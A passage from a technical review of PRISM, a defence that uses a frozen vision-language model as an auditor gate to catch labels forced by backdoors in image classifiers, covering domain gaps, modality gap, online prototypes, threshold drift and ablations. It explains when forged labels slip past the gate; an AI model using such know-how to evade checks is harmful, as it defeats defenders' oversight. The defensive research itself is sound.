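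Yu and colleagues tested whether rare concepts might also be harder to recognise by asking LLaVA, a generative VLM, true/false questions about bird species. Its accuracy was nearly 90% for some species and about 30% for others, which is below the 50% expected from random guessing. After fine-tuning on data in which all species were equally common, LLaVA did well on every species, so the difficult ones were learnable.

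But they then found almost none of the species in LLaVA's original training images, so frequency in that data cannot explain why LLaVA recognised some birds better than others. They attribute the difference to LLaVA's language model, whose training text presumably covered some of the species. CLIP's text encoder was trained only on captions, so rarity in the captions should reduce CLIP's accuracy more.

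### Class names that say little about appearance

Some class names are hard for anyone to apply without having seen examples. EuroSAT, a satellite benchmark of land use, has the classes "Annual Crop" and "Permanent Crop". *Zero-Shot Multi-Spectral Learning* (2025) tested Google's Gemini 2.5 on EuroSAT and found zero-shot accuracy well below that of fine-tuned models, which score above 90%. The paper suggests that names like these are one reason, because they don't describe what either kind of field looks like from above. Fine-tuning teaches a model to match each name to the way that kind of field looks.

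Official designations cause similar problems. *SignRAG* (2025) tested models on the 303 regulatory road signs in Ohio's manual, each undamaged and centred on a clean background. Gemini 2.5 Flash and a GPT-5 model both recognised fewer than 10% of them. The models had to produce the answer instead of scoring a list, which is harder than an auditor's job, and both now have successors. Still, the result shows that a model can misread a perfectly clear image when it does not connect the image with the right name.

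A class name can also mislead a model when its words fit something outside the class. In *DiG-IN*, Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2023) generated images that a zero-shot CLIP model confidently assigned to an ImageNet class while a classifier trained on ImageNet did not. The CLIP model mistook waffles for a "waffle iron", a spoon on a wooden table for a "wooden spoon", and the words "space bar" in front of a picture of outer space for the key on a keyboard. Augustin and colleagues then found real photographs that produced the same mistakes. Their CLIP model and PRISM's default auditor were both trained on LAION-2B, a collection of two billion image-text pairs.

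Unlike the crop names, these mistakes would make a gate accept wrong labels. If a backdoor forced the label "waffle iron" onto photographs of waffles, the auditor would support it.

Rewording a caption can change the model's answer even when the meaning stays the same. In an example from *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?* (2026), CLIP labels the same photograph a dog or a frog depending on which of two equivalent caption templates the user picks. *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders* (2025) explains that, in general, such rewording can shift the text embedding slightly and move it across a decision boundary. This hardly matters when the right class scores far above the others, but on specialised images the top scores are often close together.

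### Distinctions finer than the captions record

A caption for a seabird is more likely to read "bird on a beach" than "Laysan albatross". Yu and colleagues tested InternVL3, another generative VLM, on a set of bird photographs with increasingly specific questions. It scored 99.8% on multiple-choice questions about the broad class (bird or insect, for example), 90.8% when the options were different genera, such as albatross and gull, and 61.2% when they were species within one genus. On true/false questions about species, it scored 62.5%, where guessing would give 50%.

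An auditor doesn't always need to distinguish classes at the finest level. The middle figure is the relevant one for rejecting "gull" as the label for an albatross. If the target class is a sister species, the auditor has to make distinctions at the finest level, where InternVL3 was only somewhat better than chance.

Coarse captions can also degrade the features that the image encoder provides. LLaVA passes these features through a stage that aligns them with text. Yu and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the features from before and after that stage. Accuracy was lower with the aligned features, by 3.4 percentage points on average over five datasets and by 6.6 points on birds. When they retrained the stage on text that named the exact category, they recovered 2.6 points on dog breeds and 1.7 on car models. This suggests that part of the loss came from pairing detailed images with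 coarse captions.

This weakness gets little attention partly because the usual tests miss it. *Understanding the Fine-Grained Knowledge Capabilities of Vision-Language Models* (2026), which tested 15 VLMs, notes that popular VLM benchmarks stress reasoning and language and contain few fine-grained categories. A high score on them is therefore poor evidence that a model can audit a classifier of bird species or machine parts.

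### Overhead views, stained tissue and small pictures

Some specialised images are made differently from ordinary photographs. Satellite images, for example, are taken from directly above, and *Promptable Concept Segmentation from Above* (2026) describes this viewpoint as a mismatch with general-purpose training. On three satellite benchmarks, *Spectrally Distilled Representations Aligned with Instruction-Augmented LLMs for Satellite Imagery* (2026) found that generative VLMs transferred poorly and that CLIP models trained further on satellite images did better than general CLIP.

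Pathologists stain thin slices of tissue and photograph them through a microscope. *Patho-R1* (2025) compared CLIP-type models on five pathology datasets. General CLIP averaged 52.2% in its base size and 51.7% in its large size, while the best specialist averaged 76.1%. The larger general model did no better on average, so a defender cannot count on a bigger general auditor to close the gap. In an earlier comparison in *CPath-Omni* (2024), large general CLIP averaged 51.3% over nine datasets, with results from 19.4% to 81.2%.

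These comparisons don't show that general models misread microscope and satellite images because of how the images look. Training on pathology images and their captions teaches a model both the look of stained tissue and the vocabulary of pathology, and the specialist models' advantage could come from either.

The effect of low resolution is easier to judge because PRISM's datasets allow a rough comparison. CIFAR-10 and STL-10 share nine of their ten everyday classes, but CIFAR-10 images are 32 pixels wide and STL-10 images are 96. CLIP scored 86.7% on CIFAR-10 and 97.1% on STL-10. The datasets differ in other ways too, so the ten-point gap is at best an estimate of the effect of resolution. SVHN's images of house numbers are also 32 pixels wide, and CLIP scored 13.4% on them. If CLIP can recognise everyday objects at that size almost as well as a trained classifier does, resolution alone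 cannot explain its score on SVHN.

Qwen's 64.5% on the same digits supports this. Recent generative VLMs learn to read text in documents, signs and screens, and that text includes digits. CLIP's training pictures also contain many digits, but the captions seldom state them.

### The distance between text and image embeddings

In CLIP's shared space, images and texts do not mix. The image embeddings occupy one region and the text embeddings another, and researchers call this separation the modality gap. *Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance* (2026) defines its size as the distance between the two averages:

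$$\text{gap} = \left\lVert \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} z_i - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} t_i \right\rVert$$

where $z_i$ is the embedding of image $i$ and $t_i$ that of its caption. The cause is in dispute. *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026) reviews one account in which the two encoders start out in separate narrow cones, which training then fails to bring together. It also reviews experiments that point away from both the starting position and the data.

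At first sight this separation looks like an obvious culprit, since the gate compares images with text anchors that lie in the wrong region. But a shift that is the same for every class does no harm. Suppose every anchor $t_k$ moves by the same vector $g$. The difference between the scores of two classes is then

$$z\cdot(t_k + g) - z\cdot(t_j + g) = z\cdot(t_k - t_j)$$

and $g$ has dropped out. PRISM's margin is a difference of this kind. (The cancellation is exact only until the system rescales the moved anchors to length 1, which affects some classes more than others.)

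The experiments mostly agree with the algebra. *When Modality Gap Reduction Fails* (2026) moved the two averages steadily closer on ten classification datasets, but accuracy eventually fell. In *Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance*, the gap mostly narrowed as the encoders grew, while zero-shot accuracy went up and down. *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders* cites earlier work in which closing the gap brought consistent gains. Some training methods that shrink the gap also improve classification, but they change more than the average distance, so the gains may have another cause. Overall, the size of the gap is a poor predictor of how well an auditor will perform.

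What matters is whether each anchor points in the right direction relative to its rivals. Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Respecting Modality Gap in Post-hoc Out-of-distribution Detection*, worked out where the best prototypes would be if someone had labels for all the images. Up to rescaling, the best prototype for class $k$ is

$$w_k^* \propto \sum_{i:\,y_i = k} (1-\pi_{ik})\,z_i \;-\; \sum_{i:\,y_i \neq k} \pi_{ik}\,z_i$$

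where $\pi_{ik}$ is the probability that the prototypes assign to class $k$ for image $i$. Images of class $k$ pull the prototype towards themselves, and the badly recognised ones pull hardest. Images of other classes push it away in proportion to how easily they pass for class $k$. Every term is an image embedding, so the best prototype lies in the span of the images, meaning the set of all their weighted sums. A text anchor generally has a component outside that span. Hu and colleagues turn this into a minimum distance between the text anchors and the best prototypes:

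$$\sum_k \lVert t_k - w_k^* \rVert^2 \;\ge\; \sum_k 2\big(1 - \lVert \mathrm{Proj}(t_k) \rVert\big)$$

Here $\mathrm{Proj}(t_k)$ is the part of the anchor inside the span. If that part has length 0.8, for example, the class contributes at least 0.4 to the total. They conclude that better wording alone cannot remove the mismatch.

The theorem supports the conclusion less than it appears to, though the conclusion may well be right. The part of an anchor outside the span of the image embeddings is perpendicular to all of them, so it adds nothing to any similarity score. It only shrinks that class's scores, by leaving less of the anchor's length for the part inside the span. Embeddings in the base-size CLIP models have 512 dimensions, so a few thousand varied images will normally span the whole space, which makes the bound zero. Accuracy falls when anchors point the wrong way within the span,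 and the size of these errors can be found only by measurement.

### Misplaced anchors and encoders that cannot separate the classes

Suppose an embedding is a direction on a flat sheet of paper. Images of benign tissue point at about 20 degrees and images of tumours at about 40, while the text anchors lie at 50 degrees for "benign" and 90 for "tumour". Every image is closer to the benign anchor, so the auditor labels every image "benign". Moving the anchors to 20 and 40 degrees fixes this. But if both kinds of image were spread evenly between 15 and 45 degrees, no anchor positions would help, because the image encoder would have discarded the difference.

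A linear probe tells these two situations apart. Researchers freeze the image encoder, compute embeddings for a set of labelled images and train a simple classifier on them, which scores class $k$ as $w_k \cdot z + b_k$. PRISM's hybrid score is a special case. For embeddings of length 1 it can be written as

$$S_k = z \cdot \big(\lambda c_k + (1-\lambda)\, t_k\big)$$

which is a linear score with no constant $b_k$. So no choice of prototypes, whether they come from text, from images or from both, can classify better than the best linear classifier on the same embeddings. A high probe accuracy beside a low zero-shot accuracy points to misplaced anchors, which prototypes built from arriving images might correct. If the probe accuracy is low as well, moving prototypes cannot do much.

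For CLIP, probes usually win. *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation* (2024) found higher accuracy with a probe than with zero-shot classification on every task it compared, for two sizes of CLIP. The more recent figures from Yu and colleagues cover specialised images and generative VLMs:

| Images | Model | Multiple-choice questions | Linear probe |
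|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft from above (MTARSI) | LLaVA | 60.3% | 94.8% |
| Aircraft from above (MTARSI) | Qwen3-VL | 71.3% | 96.0% |
| Skin conditions (SkinCon) | LLaVA | 41.8% | 81.3% |
| Skin conditions (SkinCon) | Qwen3-VL | 66.5% | 72.5% |
| Aircraft models (FGVC Aircraft) | LLaVA | 58.8% | 62.5% |
| Aircraft models (FGVC Aircraft) | Qwen3-VL | 92.3% | 55.7% |

The two columns are not equally hard, because a multiple-choice question offers a few options while the probe has to choose among all classes. The probe still did far better on aircraft seen from above, which makes that result more convincing. LLaVA's image encoder comes from CLIP, whose embeddings evidently separate these aircraft well, but the models don't connect the picture to the name.

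The results for skin images are less clear. Yu and colleagues group them with the satellite images and conclude that the bottleneck in specialised fields is understanding, since the visual features remain highly discriminative. That fits LLaVA, whose probe is 39 points more accurate than its answers. Qwen3-VL's probe is only six points more accurate than its answers, and at 72.5% its accuracy is not high. Even with perfectly placed prototypes, such an auditor would still be wrong about more than a quarter of the images.

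The encoder limits performance on FGVC Aircraft, a dataset of ordinary photographs of aircraft models. The high multiple-choice scores on this dataset are partly due to the short lists of options. A probe using the features of BLIP3-o, another VLM that Yu and colleagues tested, reached 79.5%, compared with 95.4% for a model designed for fine distinctions. Moving prototypes could not close that 16-point gap.

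They also tested the link between names and appearance in reverse, by asking VLMs that can generate images to draw a bird species from its name, then running a linear probe on the drawings. With BAGEL, one of these models, the probe identified 82.4% of real photographs but only 36.6% of the drawings. Poor drawing could account for part of the drop, but a model that reliably linked the name to the bird's appearance would probably not do this badly.

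*CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) makes the related claim that CLIP fails when matching text with images, not in how it represents either one alone. The paper's proposed fix is to transform the text embeddings with a single matrix and leave the image embeddings unchanged.

The evidence is suggestive for pathology, where PRISM's gap is 45 points. *CPath-Omni* trained probes on at most 128 labelled images per class, and rival models reached about 92% on LC25000's lung images. But most of those models were specialised for pathology, so the figure may not apply to general CLIP.

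Pathology probes can also seem more accurate than they are, because a probe can learn the look of a particular slide, and a new hospital's slides will look different. *Diagnosing Verbalized Confidence in a Medical Vision-Language Model for Selective Prediction* (2026) ran zero-shot classification and a probe on the same frozen encoders. Its validation images came from the same slides as its training images, so it interpreted the probe's results only on outside data.

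### Where newer models have narrowed the gap

Vision-language models have become much better at reading since CLIP appeared in 2021, but a newer model can still be worse at other tasks. In PRISM's tests, replacing CLIP with Qwen2.5-VL raised accuracy by 51 points on house numbers, 29 on handwritten digits and 20 on traffic signs, but lowered it by 14 points on facial expressions and 17 on SUN397, a collection of scene images.

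General models still struggle with complex traffic signs, and training on the task helps more than increasing model size. In tests by *SignReasoner* (2026), the best general model, InternVL3-78B, described 68.0% of signs correctly without such training. Qwen2.5-VL improved from 48.3% with 7 billion parameters to 65.1% with 72 billion, but training the smaller version on the task raised its score to about 73%.

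On the specialised images in the table above, Qwen3-VL answered multiple-choice questions better than the older LLaVA, by 11 points for aircraft seen from above and 25 for skin conditions. True/false questions are closer to an auditor's job, because they ask whether a given label is right. On these questions for the overhead aircraft, Qwen3-VL scored 62.9%, below Qwen2.5-VL at 65.1% and LLaVA at 71.6%, even though it was the newest of the three models and the best at multiple choice.

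This favours PRISM's method of comparing all the class scores over asking a model whether the label fits. The wording of the question can also mislead the model. When Yu and colleagues added a false hint, along the lines of "the bird seems to be a black-footed albatross", Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy on true/false questions about birds fell from 71.5% to 28.7%. A gate that included the classifier's answer in its question to the auditor could introduce the same kind of hint. PRISM leaves the classifier's label out of the question.

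### What a weak auditor does to the gate

When the auditor's anchors are misplaced, correct labels get weak support. Their margins are small or negative and vary widely from image to image. PRISM sets its threshold from these margins, so it either rejects many correct labels or lowers the threshold and accepts more wrong ones. In the earlier invented example, a threshold of 0.97 rejected the label "airplane" for a cat, which had a $\Delta$ of 0.91. If real airplanes had received weaker and more scattered support, with a mean $\Delta$ of 0.98 and a standard deviation of 0.04, the threshold would have been 0.90 and the gate would have accepted the false label.

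PRISM can improve the output only by rejecting wrong labels, since any different label it substitutes for a correct one is wrong. A well-trained classifier makes few mistakes on clean images, so PRISM has few chances to help there.

On clean tissue images from LC25000, the classifier alone was right 98.7% of the time, but adding CLIP as the auditor lowered the whole system's accuracy to 87.9%. Because the classifier had mislabelled only 1.3% of the images, the audit must have turned correct labels into wrong ones for between 10.8% and 12.1% of all images. The damage could have been greater, since CLIP by itself was wrong about 46.3% of them. Xu and colleagues call the system with CLIP as direct auditor unusable for medical diagnosis.

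A low attack success rate does not show that triggered images are labelled correctly. On the traffic signs, zero-shot CLIP gave the attacker's target label to about 0.1% of triggered images, but it labelled only 25.1% of clean signs correctly. If PRISM had to rely on these text anchors alone, it would reject the forged 20 km/h limit but report some other wrong sign roughly three times out of four.

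## How are prototypes refined from the images that arrive?

PRISM relies only on text anchors at the start. When the first images arrive, the protected classifier labels each one and the auditor computes the margin for that label from the text similarities. If the gate accepts the label, PRISM adds the image's embedding to a running average for the class, which becomes the visual prototype $c_k$. Later images get the hybrid score, half from the text anchor and half from the prototype. These scores affect which images the gate accepts, and therefore which embeddings update the prototypes.

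Xu and colleagues give the update for class $k$ as

$$c_k \leftarrow \mathrm{Normalize}\!\left(\frac{N_k\,c_k + \sum_{x\in B_k} z(x)}{N_k + |B_k|}\right)$$

Here $N_k$ is the number of images accepted for the class so far, $B_k$ is the set of images accepted from the current batch, and $z(x)$ is the embedding of image $x$. Normalize rescales the result to length 1. After 900 accepted images, a batch with 100 more gets roughly a tenth of the weight. The system stores one vector and one count per class and can discard the images.

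### A misplaced anchor in two dimensions

Suppose again that embeddings are directions on a flat sheet of paper, this time for two traffic signs. No-entry images lie at 0, 10 and 20 degrees, and road-work images at 40, 50 and 60. The text anchor for "no entry" is at 0 degrees, close enough to the no-entry images. The anchor for "road work" is at 110 degrees, far from every road-work image.

With text anchors alone, the auditor scores "no entry" higher for two of the three road-work images. The gate still accepts all three labels, because its threshold follows what is usual for the class. The three images have $\Delta$ values with a mean of 0.89 and a standard deviation of 0.20, so the threshold is about 0.48 (without the skewness correction). PRISM averages them into a road-work prototype at 50 degrees, and the no-entry images give a prototype at 10 degrees. The scores then change as follows:

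| Image, labelled "road work" | Margin, text only | $\Delta$, text only | Margin, hybrid | $\Delta$, hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road work, 40° | −0.42 | 0.65 | −0.15 | 0.86 |
| Road work, 50° | −0.14 | 0.87 | +0.05 | 1.05 |
| Road work, 60° | +0.14 | 1.15 | +0.24 | 1.27 |
| No entry, 10° (wrong label) | −1.16 | 0.31 | −0.70 | 0.50 |

The auditor now classifies the middle image correctly, and the margins of the genuine road-work signs are closer together. It still misclassifies the image at 40 degrees, because the bad anchor keeps half the weight no matter how many images arrive. The prototypes alone would classify all three images correctly.

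In this example the gate would have caught the wrong label even without prototypes, because the separate threshold for each class compensates for an error that affects all of that class's images alike. Prototypes help by giving a better replacement label after a rejection and by narrowing the spread of margins, which permits a stricter threshold.

### Whose label assigns an image to a prototype?

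The correction worked because the road-work images went into the road-work average. If the auditor had assigned images by its own best guess, it would have put the ones at 40 and 50 degrees in "no entry". The "no entry" prototype would then have moved to about 24 degrees and the road-work prototype to 60, and the auditor would still have mislabelled both images as "no entry".

Xu and colleagues don't say which label PRISM uses. Their formula counts the verified images "assigned to class $k$" without specifying which model assigns them, and binyxu's README doesn't either. The protected classifier's label is the most natural reading, since the gate tests that label and an accepted image leaves the system with it.

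The results on GTSRB, a dataset of German traffic signs, also suggest that the prototypes were built using the protected classifiers' labels rather than CLIP's. The classifiers were right about 98% of the time, while CLIP was right for only about a quarter of the images. Averaging images by CLIP's labels would therefore mostly have mixed different signs together. Visual prototypes raised the system's clean accuracy by eight points, which is hard to explain if three-quarters of the labels behind them were wrong. This is still an inference, and the system's code could disprove it.

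If the inference is right, the auditor gets its specialised knowledge from the model it is supposed to check. This lets the method work in a field where CLIP performs poorly, but it also makes the auditor somewhat less independent. Xu and colleagues stress that the VLM's weights stay frozen, so nobody can tamper with them during deployment, but the prototypes, which contribute half of every score, are not frozen.

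How much misclassified images distort a prototype depends on how often the classifier is wrong. Suppose the average cat and the average dog have embeddings with a cosine similarity of 0.80. If 2% of the images behind the dog prototype are really cats, the prototype's similarity to the average cat rises to about 0.807, which adds less than 0.004 to the hybrid score. If 10% are cats, the similarity rises to 0.835 and the score by almost 0.018. CLIP's text similarities often separate classes by only a few hundredths, so the larger increase could matter.

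Confusions between similar classes are the mistakes most likely to enter a prototype, because their margins fall within the gate's tolerance. Over time, the auditor may therefore learn the classifier's recurring confusions. Forced labels that pass the gate could also enter the prototypes.

The classifier still cannot influence the image encoder or the text anchors. However, the text anchors may affect the score less than their equal weight suggests. Images and texts occupy separate regions of CLIP's space, so two images usually have a much higher cosine similarity than an image and a caption. Image-to-image similarities may also differ more between classes, and if they do, the visual half of the score will often decide the result.

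### Cumulative and exponential averages

PRISM uses a cumulative average, in which every accepted image counts about equally however old it is. The usual alternative is an exponential average:

$$c_k \leftarrow (1-\beta)\,c_k + \beta\,z$$

Each new image multiplies the weight of every older image by $1-\beta$. With $\beta = 0.01$, an older image's weight halves about every 69 images.

Xu and colleagues chose the cumulative form for robustness against "temporal distribution shifts", reasoning that an exponential average follows local drift. This reasoning holds for temporary disturbances. If 100 unusual images are accepted after 10,000 normal ones, they make up 1% of a cumulative average but 63% of an exponential one with $\beta = 0.01$.

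Lasting changes favor the exponential average. If a road authority replaces its cameras after 10,000 images of a class, the cumulative prototype needs another 10,000 images before the new camera accounts for half of it, while the exponential one needs 69. The PRISM ablation doesn't compare the two averages, so the choice between them rests on reasoning alone.

PRISM's formula changes the prototype even more slowly than a true average would. It rescales the old prototype to length 1 before weighting it, but the average of the new embeddings is shorter than 1 because they point in slightly different directions. If that average has a length of 0.8, 100 new images count as only 80.

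Other recent systems discard older data by design. *PROTON* (Das, Wasalathilaka and colleagues, 2026) keeps a queue of up to 100 recent embeddings per class, dropping the oldest when it is full, and uses it to detect unfamiliar images sent to medical VLMs. Results hardly changed for queue lengths from 10 to 200. However, the main test had only 150 images of each listed class, so the longest queues may never have filled, and the result is little evidence about the effect of discarding old embeddings. *T-QPM* (2026) recomputes its class averages from scratch at every time step to follow gradual visual drift. It averages patterns of class probabilities rather than embeddings, and it takes them from labelled images, which PRISM's defender doesn't have.

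### The first images

A prototype or threshold based on two or three images is mostly noise. During warm-up, PRISM therefore phases in the skewness correction over about the first 100 images and uses the first batch of 256 unlabelled images as an initialisation window. It scores with text anchors only until enough clean images have arrived.

Xu and colleagues don't make clear how the gate works during the warm-up, before it has any statistics. They write that prototypes are updated only from accepted images once the warm-up ends, which suggests that the first batch enters unfiltered. But they also write that triggered images fail the gate even before any prototype exists. That would require a threshold, and they don't give starting values for the mean or standard deviation.

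The other question is how many images are enough, and whether every class must have that many. In GTSRB, the 20 km/h limit makes up 0.54% of the training images, so a batch of 256 contains one or two. With a single image, the estimated spread is zero apart from a tiny floor that PRISM adds for numerical stability, so the threshold sits just below that image's $\Delta$. The gate would then reject about half of the genuine 20 km/h signs that followed, until it accepted one with a higher $\Delta$, which would widen the estimate.

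A worse problem would arise if PRISM switched to hybrid scoring one class at a time. In an invented but plausible example, an image has a similarity of 0.28 to its own class's text anchor, 0.20 to another class's anchor, and 0.60 to that other class's prototype. The correct class has no prototype yet, so it scores 0.28, while the other class scores $(0.60 + 0.20)/2 = 0.40$. The correct label then has a negative margin only because its class lacks a prototype. If the gate rejected such labels, the class would never get one.

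Das and colleagues avoid this by using only text scores until every class has five images. This is safe but can be slow. For a class as rare as the 20 km/h sign, the fifth image would arrive after about 930 images on average.

Once a class has images, its prototype can settle quickly. In one test on photographs of the retina, the prototypes reached a cosine similarity above 0.99 with their final versions within about 55 images. However, the test had only two listed classes, and a prototype can settle in the wrong place.

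### What learning only from accepted images does to the threshold

After the warm-up, PRISM updates the prototypes and the threshold statistics only from accepted images. This excludes most images with forged labels, but also the correctly labeled images with the lowest scores. The mean of the remaining scores is therefore too high and their spread too narrow, and both errors raise the next threshold.

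An idealised calculation shows the size of the effect. Suppose $\Delta$ for correct labels follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the gate removes everything below a cut $a$. With $\varphi$ for the normal density and $\Phi$ for the share of the distribution below a value, the accepted images have

$$h = \frac{\varphi(a)}{1-\Phi(a)}, \qquad \text{mean} = h, \qquad \text{variance} = 1 + a h - h^2$$

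At $a = -2$, $h$ is 0.055 and the standard deviation falls to 0.942. The recomputed threshold is $0.055 - 2 \times 0.942 = -1.83$. If the gate keeps applying the new threshold to fresh images and recomputing it, the threshold rises by less each time and settles near −1.73.

The skewness correction makes the drift worse. A normal distribution without its lower tail is positively skewed, and PRISM responds to positive skewness by raising the threshold. Repeating the calculation with the correction gives a very different end point:

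| Stage | Cut without correction | Correct labels rejected | Cut with correction | Correct labels rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | −2.00 | 2.3% | −2.00 | 2.3% |
| After one recalculation | −1.83 | 3.4% | −1.72 | 4.2% |
| Settled | −1.73 | 4.2% | −1.32 | 9.3% |

These figures assume that each recalculation discards all earlier data. PRISM's cumulative statistics keep it, which slows the drift. If the first batch enters unfiltered, then by the time the gate has accepted ten times as many images, the cut would have reached about −1.80 without the correction and −1.66 with it. At −1.66, the gate would reject almost 5% of correct labels. An exponential average would give the unfiltered batch less and less weight, and so approach the limit much sooner. This is a better reason to prefer cumulative statistics than protection against shifts in general.

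Improving prototypes have the opposite effect, leaving the threshold too lenient for a while. In the traffic-sign example, the mean $\Delta$ of genuine road-work signs rose from 0.89 to 1.06 once the prototypes existed, but cumulative statistics still include the low early values, which lower the mean and widen the spread. In a field where prototypes help a lot, this effect could outweigh the upward drift for a long time.

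On CIFAR-10, the gate rejected 5.8% of correct labels on average. Drift from a starting rate of 2.3% could explain some of the excess, but so could a lower tail heavier than a normal distribution's. Plotting the rejection rate of correct labels against the number of images seen would show which explanation is right.

Selective updating also affects the prototypes. The formula that Hu and colleagues derived for the best possible prototypes moves each prototype towards images of its own class, most strongly towards the badly recognised ones, and away from images of other classes. PRISM leaves out the worst recognised images, gives the rest equal weight and does not move prototypes away from images of other classes. A plain average takes little computation and is hard to destabilise, but it will tend to represent the typical members of a class better than the unusual ones.

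### How much do online updates and prototypes contribute?

In the ablation that tested the skewness correction, Xu and colleagues also removed the online update and the visual prototypes in turn:

| Version | GTSRB clean accuracy | GTSRB attack success | CIFAR-100 clean accuracy | CIFAR-100 attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 92.3% | 3.4% | 71.4% | 0.2% |
| No online update | 87.9% | 23.7% | 70.8% | 5.0% |
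| No visual prototypes | 84.3% | 8.5% | 69.8% | 2.1% |

(A summary in the main text of their paper labels the CIFAR-100 results as CIFAR-10.)

On traffic signs, both components matter. Removing the online update raised the success rate of all eleven attacks, from 0% to 41.2% for the visible patch and from 2.4% to 3.6% for one clean-image attack. Removing the prototypes lowered clean accuracy under every attack, by 0.6 to 13.1 points, and let more attacks through in nine of the eleven.

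Without updates, nearly a quarter of attacks succeeded, even though zero-shot CLIP almost never predicted the attacker's label on these signs. This is possible because the gate checks the classifier's label against a threshold instead of using CLIP's own prediction. When the anchors are badly placed, the defender has to loosen that threshold to keep accuracy up, and forged labels then pass.

The same trade-off explains why the version without updates has better clean accuracy but much worse security than the version without prototypes. Each version ran at its own best settings, and those settings led to different balances between rejecting too much and accepting too much. The difference is therefore not evidence that updating matters mainly for security and prototypes mainly for accuracy.

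The two components also overlap, because the prototypes need updates to improve. Xu and colleagues describe the version without updates as static gating, which doesn't make clear whether that version kept any prototypes from the first batch.

The effects are small on CIFAR-100, a dataset of everyday object images in 100 classes. CLIP's text anchors are much better there, so the prototypes have less to correct. This fits the domain-gap explanation, although two datasets can't establish a trend.

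The ablation does not compare prototypes built from the classifier's labels with prototypes built from the auditor's own labels, though this comparison would reveal the most about independence. If the auditor's labels worked nearly as well, a defender could keep the auditor fully separate from the classifier.

### Learning prototypes from the model's own predictions

Methods for out-of-distribution detection have no protected classifier to learn from, so they show what a gatekeeper might lose through such separation. They are a form of test-time adaptation, which adjusts a deployed model or its scoring using the unlabelled images it receives.

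Hu and colleagues start with prototypes equal to the text anchors and move them a little after each suitable image. The targets are soft: CLIP's text-based probabilities $p_k$ for all classes instead of a single label. Working out the gradient of their loss gives the update

$$w_k \leftarrow \mathrm{Normalize}\!\left(w_k + \frac{\eta}{\kappa}\,(p_k - q_k)\,z\right)$$

where $w_k$ is the prototype, $q_k$ is the probability that the current prototypes assign to class $k$, $\eta$ is a step size that shrinks with the number of images, and $\kappa$ is a temperature. An image pulls a prototype closer when the text anchors give that class more probability than the prototypes do, and pushes it away when they give less.

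The method also skips doubtful images. It adds a set of unrelated words to the class names and computes the share of CLIP's probability that goes to the real classes. If the share is above a limit $\beta$, the image updates the class prototypes. If it is below $1-\beta$, the image updates a second set of prototypes, which represent images from outside the classes. If it is in between, neither set changes. PRISM has no equivalent of the second set, so it learns nothing from the images whose labels it rejects.

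The theory bounds the regret, which is the total loss of the changing prototypes minus that of the best fixed prototypes chosen in hindsight. After $N$ images, regret is at most a constant times $\sqrt{N}$, so the average regret per image shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{N}$. The theorem assumes that the gradients stay bounded. Textbook proofs of such results also require the set of permitted prototypes to be convex, but these prototypes lie on the surface of a sphere, which is not convex.

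The more important limit is that the theorem defines "best" by agreement with CLIP's own predictions, so prototypes can reach the optimum and still be wrong about the images. In the update formula, the text-based probabilities have their own temperature, $\tau$. If $\kappa$ equalled $\tau$, then $p_k$ and $q_k$ would be identical at the start for every image, every update would be zero, and the prototypes would never leave the text anchors. The prototypes therefore learn only because the temperatures differ. With $\kappa$ above $\tau$, the targets are sharper than the prototypes' own predictions, so each image pulls the prototype of the class CLIP already favours towards it.

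That can work well when CLIP is mostly right. On ImageNet, with a threshold that accepts 95% of images from the listed classes, the method let through 12.79% of foreign images, against 18.92% for AdaNeg, an earlier method that also updates prototypes from the test stream. On a collection like GTSRB, where CLIP misclassifies about three in four images, the same rule would mostly reinforce errors. PRISM's classifier labels add knowledge that CLIP's predictions lack, but they also make PRISM dependent on the classifier.

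Das and colleagues also take labels from the VLM's own predictions. Their system adds an image to the queue of its most probable class if the probability of that class is at least 0.7. It then combines the distance to the nearest prototype with maximum concept matching, the text-based score described earlier. The prototypes get more weight when the text-based scores vary widely.

They tested it on FLAIR, a VLM for photographs of the retina, with "normal" and "diabetic retinopathy" as the listed classes. The measure is the chance that a random foreign image looks more foreign to the system than a random familiar one, so 50% is a coin toss:

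| Foreign images | Text-based score alone | With prototypes |
|---|---|---|
| Other eye diseases | 53.9% | 62.7% |
| Retinas from an ultra-wide-field camera | 42.4% | 66.3% |
| Everyday photographs | 76.4% | 84.5% |

The gain is largest for the unfamiliar camera. Its eye images have normal class probabilities, but their embeddings lie away from the prototypes. This gain would also have a drawback for PRISM, because a defender usually wants to accept a correctly labelled image from a new camera. PRISM's margin gives some protection because the subtraction cancels any change that lowers the similarity to every prototype equally, but it doesn't cancel a change that affects some classes more than others.

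The method needs a reasonable supply of familiar images. When they made up 70% of the stream, the score for the unfamiliar camera was 66.3%. At 30% it fell to 58.5%, and at 10% to 50.9%, which is no better than chance but still above the text-based score. The prototypes still helped when Das and colleagues deliberately sent 30% of the images to the wrong queue. The system then averaged 65.5%, against 57.6% for the text-based score alone. They describe both figures as averages for the unfamiliar-camera test, but 57.6% matches the text-based score's average over all three kinds of foreign image in the table. If both figures are averages over all three, the system's comparable score without the sorting errors was 71.2%.

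The evidence for the confidence rule is contradictory. In one test, adding the rule raised the score for the unfamiliar camera from 62.7% to 66.3%. But Das and colleagues report 66.2% with a confidence limit of 0.5, which is the same as having no rule, because the more probable of two classes always has a probability of at least 0.5. The two results cannot both describe the same system, and the second suggests that filtering by confidence made almost no difference on these images.

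The text side can adapt as well. *TTL* (Ye, Liao and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the text prompts using test images the system has labelled itself, and reports better detection than earlier methods on two standard benchmarks. An auditor could use the same approach to move a misplaced anchor instead of adding a visual prototype beside it. That would remove the permanent half-weight on the bad anchor that left one road-work sign misread in the example. It would also remove the only part of PRISM's score that the test stream cannot change.

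## Can the auditor be fitted to a specialised field or to the protected classifier?

PRISM fits its auditor to a field using only the unlabelled images that arrive. Many defenders have more to work with. A hospital may still hold the images its classifier learned from, it may have a pathologist who can label a few dozen slides, or it may find a VLM that another team has trained on tissue. Any of these could make the auditor more knowledgeable, but some would also expose it to the backdoor:

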